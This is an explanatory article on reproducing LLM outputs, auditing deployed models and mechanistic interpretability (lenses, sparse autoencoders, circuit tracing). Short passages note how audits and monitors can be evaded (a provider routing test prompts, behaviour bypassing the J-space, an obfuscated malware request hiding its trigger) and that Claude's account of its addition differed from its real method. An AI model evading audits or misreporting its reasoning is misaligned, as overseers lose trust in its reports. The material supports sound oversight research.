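A developer who reruns a failed request once and gets a good answer has learned very little. Suppose "New York City", which appeared in 8 of the 1,000 completions, had been a serious error. One rerun would miss it 99.2% of the time. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing the error at least once in *n* runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ,

and it would take 373 runs to reach 95%. Even that may be optimistic. A quiet test server may use the same batch size every time and repeat the same rounding, so the error might never appear there.

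To reproduce an answer, it helps to record the full input (including hidden instructions and tool results), the exact version of the language model, the sampling settings, the numerical format, and the software and hardware. But Qin and colleagues note that without deterministic inference, whether an operator can reproduce a request also depends on the server's load and stored results at the time.

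Someone with the weights can also feed the network the original input followed by the answer it gave. Each forward pass then starts from the recorded text, so a near-tie can't make the replay diverge. The scores may still differ slightly from the originals. When Qin and colleagues did this with Llama in vLLM's ordinary mode, only 53 of 384 sets of scores matched exactly.

### Auditing a system that differs from the deployed one

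Du and colleagues warn that an auditor's copy may fail to reproduce a logged answer because it uses a different numerical format. A mismatch alone is therefore not evidence that someone tampered with the log. Similar test results also don't prove that two systems are the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized networks scored almost the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, so an auditor who can only send queries could easily miss that a quantized network had replaced the original.

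More sensitive tests compare many outputs statistically. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that such a test can detect a 4-bit network served in place of a 16-bit one, but only with suitable prompts, and that the result also depends on the language model. A dishonest provider might recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original network.

An auditor who tests the network without its surrounding software can overestimate or underestimate the product's risk. The network may answer a dangerous request that the service's classifiers would have blocked, or appear harmless because it lacks the tools it has in the real product. The audit's conclusions apply to the configuration the auditor tested, and extending them to the deployed one requires further evidence.

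Making every answer repeatable wouldn't solve this, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether. A repeatable answer at temperature zero shows only the network's top choice, even if a harmful alternative was almost as probable. Auditors who want to know how often a service misbehaves have to sample it many times at the settings its users get.

### When the picture is good enough

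The fixed-function picture works well when the top token has a large lead, or when several different texts would be equally acceptable. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the test outcomes agreed for 97.6%. The same language model was less consistent on maths problems, where changing the format changed whether the answer was right 19% of the time. A developer who cares about outcomes should measure how often they change, because the amount of changed text is a poor guide.

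The picture is also accurate for much laboratory work. A researcher who repeats a forward pass on the same machine, with the same software, numerical format and batch, will normally get the same activations. If an intervention on one of those activations then changes the output, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

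## How do engineers picture the inside of a language model?

Engineers need pictures of a network's structure to work out what its numbers do, even when a forward pass is repeatable. A useful picture helps them decide where to look for a piece of information and predict what should happen when they remove or change a part. Researchers developed most of these pictures between 2020 and 2022, in experiments on language models much smaller than today's. Later work has supported some of their claims and revised others.

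### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an attention head writes in layer 2 can stay there until some part of layer 20 uses it. This differs from the natural picture of a network as an assembly line, in which each layer hands its results to the next. The transformers they studied had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, but the addition works the same way in large ones.

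If this picture is right, parts in distant layers can work together directly. Removing one layer should also do limited damage, because what the other layers wrote still gets through. And the parts should have to share space in the stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a stream of 768 numbers at each position, but the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in its 12 layers all write to it, so they can't each have their own number.

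A list of what each layer adds can be correct as a sum and still mislead readers about what each layer is needed for. Suppose layer 5 adds 2 points to the score for "Paris". Removing layer 5 may not lower the score by 2, because every later layer receives the changed stream and may now add something different. A layer can also erase information by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added.

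### Reading the stream halfway through

If every layer adds to the same vector, an engineer can stop partway through and treat the vector as the final one. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 by taking vectors from earlier layers and applying the weights that normally turn the last vector into token scores. This method is called the logit lens, after "logit", the technical word for such a score. In the later layers, the scores often looked like rough versions of the final prediction, which suggested that the network forms a prediction early and refines it at each layer.

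The logit lens often produced gibberish when applied to earlier layers, perhaps because the network represents the same thing differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which uses a separate correction for each layer, trained to bring that layer's reading as close as possible to the network's final output. The tuned lens predicts that output better than the logit lens does.

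But a method can predict the output well without showing what a layer contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt had the answer "red" and required an unstated intermediate step, "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards but did not show "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from a constant it adds regardless of the input.

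Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which is based on cause and effect. If someone changes an activation very slightly, the vectors at the final layer change too, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for 1,000 short texts and took the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over texts and over positions t′ ≥ t.

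Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To read an activation, engineers multiply it by J_ℓ, the Jacobian averaged over many texts, and then apply the network's usual final steps. This produces a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make more likely across many contexts. They use an average because the Jacobian for a single text also reflects how the network uses the activation in that particular text. Leaving out the multiplication by J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

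*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains why later positions matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but quite likely to come soon. He notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the tests.

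Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found those steps most reliably in every set, but through most of the network it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The middle layers therefore also hold intermediate results, such as 21, that aren't rough guesses at the final answer, so the picture of each layer refining a prediction fits the last layers better than the middle ones.

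### Layers as stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The networks kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. From this and other experiments, the researchers proposed four stages of processing. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next ones build up information about the people, things and task in the text. Later layers turn this information into candidates for the next token, and the last ones refine the choice.

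In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped, shuffled and reversed the middle layers of two older language models, Llama 2 and BERT, and performance fell gradually. But when they replaced the middle layers with copies of a single one, performance collapsed. The middle layers therefore seem to represent information in a shared way but perform different computations. Layer order mattered more for mathematical and reasoning tasks than for others, as one would expect if later steps in those tasks need the results of earlier ones.

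These results fit the shared channel much better than the assembly line. They don't show that a deleted layer was doing nothing, since other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. And because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, the network could have a high average score while failing completely on the hard ones.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found three bands of layers, with boundaries at about layers 38 and 92. In the first band, the J-lens shows mostly noise. In the middle band it shows concepts that persist over several tokens, and in the last it shows the next token. A lens that fails in early layers would produce the same first boundary, so the researchers tested for this boundary without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' token vectors, and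 varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

The boundaries between the three bands are less certain than they look. Gurnee and his colleagues measured only 25 layers, which they say makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight language model, showed four or five partly overlapping bands. An engineer can use the bands to decide where to start looking, but the boundaries may fall at different depths in another network.

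### Attention heads as lookups

Engineers often picture attention as a lookup, in which the query describes what to find, the keys describe what each position offers, and the values hold the content to copy. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example in their two-layer networks, the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a text mentions "Katya Orlova", with one token for each name, and "Katya" appears again later. The network can predict "Orlova" in three steps:

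1. In an earlier layer, a head adds to the position of "Orlova" the information that "Katya" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Katya" matches this information, so "Orlova" gets a large share of the attention.
3. The head copies information about "Orlova" to the current position, which raises the score of "Orlova" as the next token.

Induction heads need a network with at least two layers. Because they depend only on repetition, they should work even on nonsense, so researchers can look for them by giving a network the same string of random tokens twice.

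Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads appeared suddenly during training, just as the networks got much better at using earlier text. They suggested that these heads might explain most in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their evidence was strong and causal for small networks without feed-forward layers, but mostly correlational for larger ones.

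Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later tested this claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling different kinds of heads. They found that performance on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in larger language models. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Many of them started as induction heads earlier in training. The copying mechanism is real, but it explains less of in-context learning than Olsson and her colleagues proposed.

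A position can get a large share of the attention and still contribute almost nothing, if its value is close to zero or no later layer uses what the head copied. The lookup picture can also lead people to overlook this and treat a chart of attention shares as an explanation. Barez and colleagues recount a dispute over this practice that began soon after transformers became popular.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

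Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar picture of the other half of each layer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward network calculates

output = g(x·k₁)v₁ + g(x·k₂)v₂ + …,

where x is the vector from the stream and g is the simple rule that the layer applies to each number. Each neuron has a key k, its incoming weights, and a value v, its outgoing weights. When x matches the key, the neuron adds its value to the stream. If these really are memories, each neuron should respond to a recognisable pattern in the text and make certain tokens more likely.

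Researchers sampled neurons from every layer of a 16-layer language model and asked people to look for patterns in the texts that activated each one most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every neuron sampled. The patterns in lower layers were often superficial, such as texts ending in a particular word, while upper layers had more neurons that responded to a topic, such as television shows.

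But the layer combines many entries at once. Hundreds of neurons were active together, and in at least about two-thirds of cases, the token the layer ranked highest was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. So finding a neuron that responds to a fact doesn't mean the fact is stored only there.

Nanda uses the Michael Jordan example to describe how the memory picture has developed. At the position of "Jordan", the network combines that token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". The feed-forward layers then add much of what the network has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago. They do this before the network reaches the words about his sport, and attention retrieves the relevant part later.

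In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the results of a standard causal method for locating facts were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The layer where someone finds a stored fact may therefore not be the best one to edit when correcting it.

### More features than dimensions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now treat directions in the space of activations as the basic units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define features as such directions in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread one concept over many neurons to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the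 products.

A space of two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in a third feature if it accepts some interference. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading for feature 1 is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃, and the other two readings follow the same pattern.

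| Features switched on | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After negative numbers become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, removing the negative numbers recovers it exactly. With two on, each appears at half strength, and with all three on, they cancel out. The arrangement works if the features are rarely on together. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only about 3 cases in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if each is on half the time.

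This way of packing features is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in small networks. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare, arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, but kept only the most important ones when features were common. A real language model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Each pair therefore interferes much less than in the triangle.

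Superposition explains why single neurons are hard to label. But the toy networks used to study it were given predefined features that varied independently, and nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Some properties also take more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle. When they changed an activation's position on the circle, the network's answers to questions about counting days changed.

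### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If features share dimensions, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on another network's activations. It converts an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *a*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce

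‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for using many features or activating them strongly.

The triangle shows why the method needs a penalty. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same activation as strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The penalty favours the first description, which has a total strength of 2 instead of 5. But this preference is an assumption about how the network works, and engineers can't confirm it from the activation alone.

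In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a large commercial language model, training autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

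The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a language model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Other problems affect the features themselves:

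- **Splitting.** One feature in a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three. There may be no single correct level of detail.
- **Absorption.** A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" stays off for certain words. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of "short". Every "short" starts with S, so the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by putting that information into a feature for "short" and leaving the general one off. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss those cases.
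- **Instability.** Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Features can be useful even if they aren't unique. The Golden Gate Bridge intervention worked whether or not another training run would have found the same direction. But a list of extracted features isn't an inventory of the concepts in a network, so an auditor can't treat a missing feature as evidence of a missing concept. Researchers also train related systems to imitate a layer's computation, and use them in replacement models to trace how a model produces a single answer.

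### A workspace made of words

The J-lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, usually no more than about 25. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. As *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes, the directions for different tokens may overlap, so the researchers have to search for a small combination that fits an activation well.

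Gurnee and his colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. They claim that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

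The researchers' main evidence comes from swapping one concept for another during a forward pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", it answered 6. On 50 similar prompts, a swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

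Swapping the intermediate concepts worked about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth, so this is evidence against that explanation. The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part inside the J-space, typically with 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space values fixed.

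The J-space affects only some of what the network does. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. This test used only eight passages. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across many layers. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the network could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

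The findings also revise the picture of the residual stream as a channel equally open to everything. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. The researchers also disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best passed these directions between positions. This changed the J-lens readings considerably, but changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

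Nanda considers the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling, although his own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B only partly succeeded. Tests with several languages and misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable. On questions that involve an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. He suspects his questions were too easy and pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic's language models.

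The comparison with the brain is more doubtful. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, call the work a landmark but list several differences. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else. Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself in loops, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. Four other commentators, who study AI consciousness, write that the case for a global workspace is "not conclusive".

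Dehaene and Naccache also thought at first that 25 active concepts was a lot, compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. A later experiment reduced that difference. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens readings at any position, and only one or two in a single layer. With a list of animals, dozens of animal words appeared, including some that the network had not yet read. They are therefore better understood as one category than as dozens of separate memories.

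Engineers can use the J-lens without settling the comparison. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses it to find words that describe directions in the residual stream. But the lens produces only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words, and a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Methods that translate activations into whole sentences can express such relations, but they take more computation and may include false details. Some J-lens readings also make no sense. When researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, or 101 at double strength.

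Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then check in other ways. It would be risky to treat a clean reading as proof that nothing is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it until it became automatic.

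## Can a single answer be traced step by step?

A list of the features active at a token doesn't show which features raised or lowered which others, or how those effects reached the output. Researchers also need to know this to explain an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for drawing these connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

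### From a replacement model to a graph

The researchers begin by training a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of the original. Theirs imitates the feed-forward layers and keeps the original attention layers. It consists of transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they turn the input to a feed-forward layer into that layer's output instead of rebuilding the input. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic used, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

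a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, ŷ_ℓ approximates the feed-forward output, and W and D are weights. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. As with autoencoders, training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features.

The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Replacements imitate the original model only roughly. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded very easy predictions. Errors build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

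To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record its attention shares and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and freeze both at those values. They also add an error term to each imitated feed-forward output, equal to the difference between it and the true output. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms would make up the difference however poor the imitation was.

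Freezing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

contribution of feature s to feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t.

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature also contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens.

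Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the nodes and arrows that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer research model completed one prompt with the acronym "DAG", and three of its features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

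The graph describes the replacement, so conclusions drawn from it about the original network are still hypotheses. The researchers test these hypotheses by changing features in the original during a run. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

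### What the graph leaves out

Error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. They mark computation that the features didn't capture, and a path that reaches one can't be traced any further. Ameisen and his colleagues ran into this problem when they studied Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

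The graph also can't show why the network attended to one position rather than another, because the method freezes the attention shares. It can only show what information moved between positions. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues about an aunt called Sally, Claude predicts "Sally" when the word "Aunt" comes up a second time, and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show the matching step that makes an induction head attend to that name, a step researchers had already worked out in much simpler networks.

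Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the letter to a feature for text that follows "(b)", without showing how the network had picked out 1945 as correct. Investigating further, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features mattered, though the automatic graph had missed their role.

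A standard graph also leaves out inactive features, although the features a network suppresses can explain its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for well-known people and things switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

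Addition is a useful test because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each feature. They then traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "calc: 36+59=".

One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. Another path computed the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that combination, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by nearly 5 and still lead to the right answer. The full graph also had a path of intermediate precision.

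The features for combinations work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the network needs some step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature received separate contributions p from the first number and q from the second, and became active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

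If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that detects "the sum is 5" in general therefore can't work directly from the two numbers. It needs an intermediate layer of features that recognise particular combinations.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and Claude answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 would. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The researchers caution against reading much into such details.

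The combination feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the network had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the mechanism is more than a memorised answer to one sum.

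When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. The estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact when they suppressed the last-digit path, which is evidence against carrying because the tens digit in the school method depends on the carry from the last digits. The answer of 98 is weaker evidence and doesn't by itself rule out carrying, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and carried correctly would also get 98. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

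### Clocks, pizzas and rules of thumb

Other researchers have found different methods of addition in other networks. Some of the clearest results concern small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network places each number on a circle, giving the number a the coordinates (cos ka, sin ka), where k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to add their angles:

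cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka × cos kb − sin ka × sin kb.

This became known as the "clock" algorithm. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues described another, the "pizza" algorithm, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Networks that use it also place the numbers on a circle, but take the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. The direction of this midpoint gives half the combined angle, and the feed-forward layer then doubles it. This avoids multiplying the inputs, which is harder for a network with ReLU than calculating an absolute value.

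The two methods can give the same answers but leave different traces in the scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formula for the pizza score of a possible answer c. Leaving out scale, the two scores for one circle are

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score also depends on the difference between a and b. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 3 and 9 on a clock face, the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction, so the score is zero for every c. The network then has to rely on other circles with different values of k. Researchers couldn't tell the two methods apart by looking only at correct answers, but they could by comparing the scores.

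*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza differ in their detailed steps but are versions of the same abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5 is 11. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out one.

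Ameisen and colleagues relate their findings to two studies of language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", in which many rules of thumb each favour some answers, such as those within a certain range or with a certain remainder. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look much the same, and the graph also shows how they feed into one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found directions in the activations that represent a number's size and its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and proposed that the models use a version of the clock algorithm.

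These findings conflict less than their names suggest. A network trained only on modular addition has no need to estimate the size of a sum, so we can learn little from it about how Claude adds 36 and 59. The rules of thumb and the trigonometry may partly be two descriptions of the same process, one based on neurons or features and the other on the shape of the whole representation. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But some important features in Claude, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a trigonometric description. Some of the less important features, which repeat at roughly regular intervals, may be by-products of the periodic way the network represents numbers.

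The clock and the pizza show that networks trained on the same task can use different algorithms, so finding an algorithm in one network doesn't mean the next one will use it too.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They published only the successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture a small fraction of what the network did. The proportion could be quite different in ordinary use, since they did not choose the prompts at random.

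A graph also explains only one token. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. At that rate, tracing every token of a 300-token answer separately would take 300 to 600 hours. In practice, researchers choose a token where they think something interesting happened, and they can choose the wrong one.

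The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method on a task that other researchers had already analysed. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the network should complete with a later year. The earlier study had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the given one and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire's graph also led to features that favoured later years, without the original study's laborious experiments.

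But the overall picture was messier. One highly ranked feature favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when that year was 1711. One influential feature favoured small numbers. Others responded to properties with no obvious relevance to the task, such as whether a number was even. Goodfire chose all the features using a single prompt and suggests that combining several might have given a cleaner circuit. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the network's own neurons.

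Other researchers have applied the method to more language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Once the transcoders exist, calculating a graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two, so most of the remaining work is interpretation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

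### Whose categories are they?

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object to this reliance on human interpretation. Researchers name the features, decide which ones belong together and draw the simplified diagram. Pafla and colleagues argue that the diagram's categories are therefore often the researchers' own. People may then mistake a category they imposed for a discovery about the network.

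Anthropic's own work gives this worry some support. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that meant "say 'during'", using twelve prompts that Claude completes with that word. No single feature was active on all twelve, so anyone who draws a "say 'during'" box has to combine narrower features. In the addition study, they also mislabelled features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 meant that the sum ends in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every sum.

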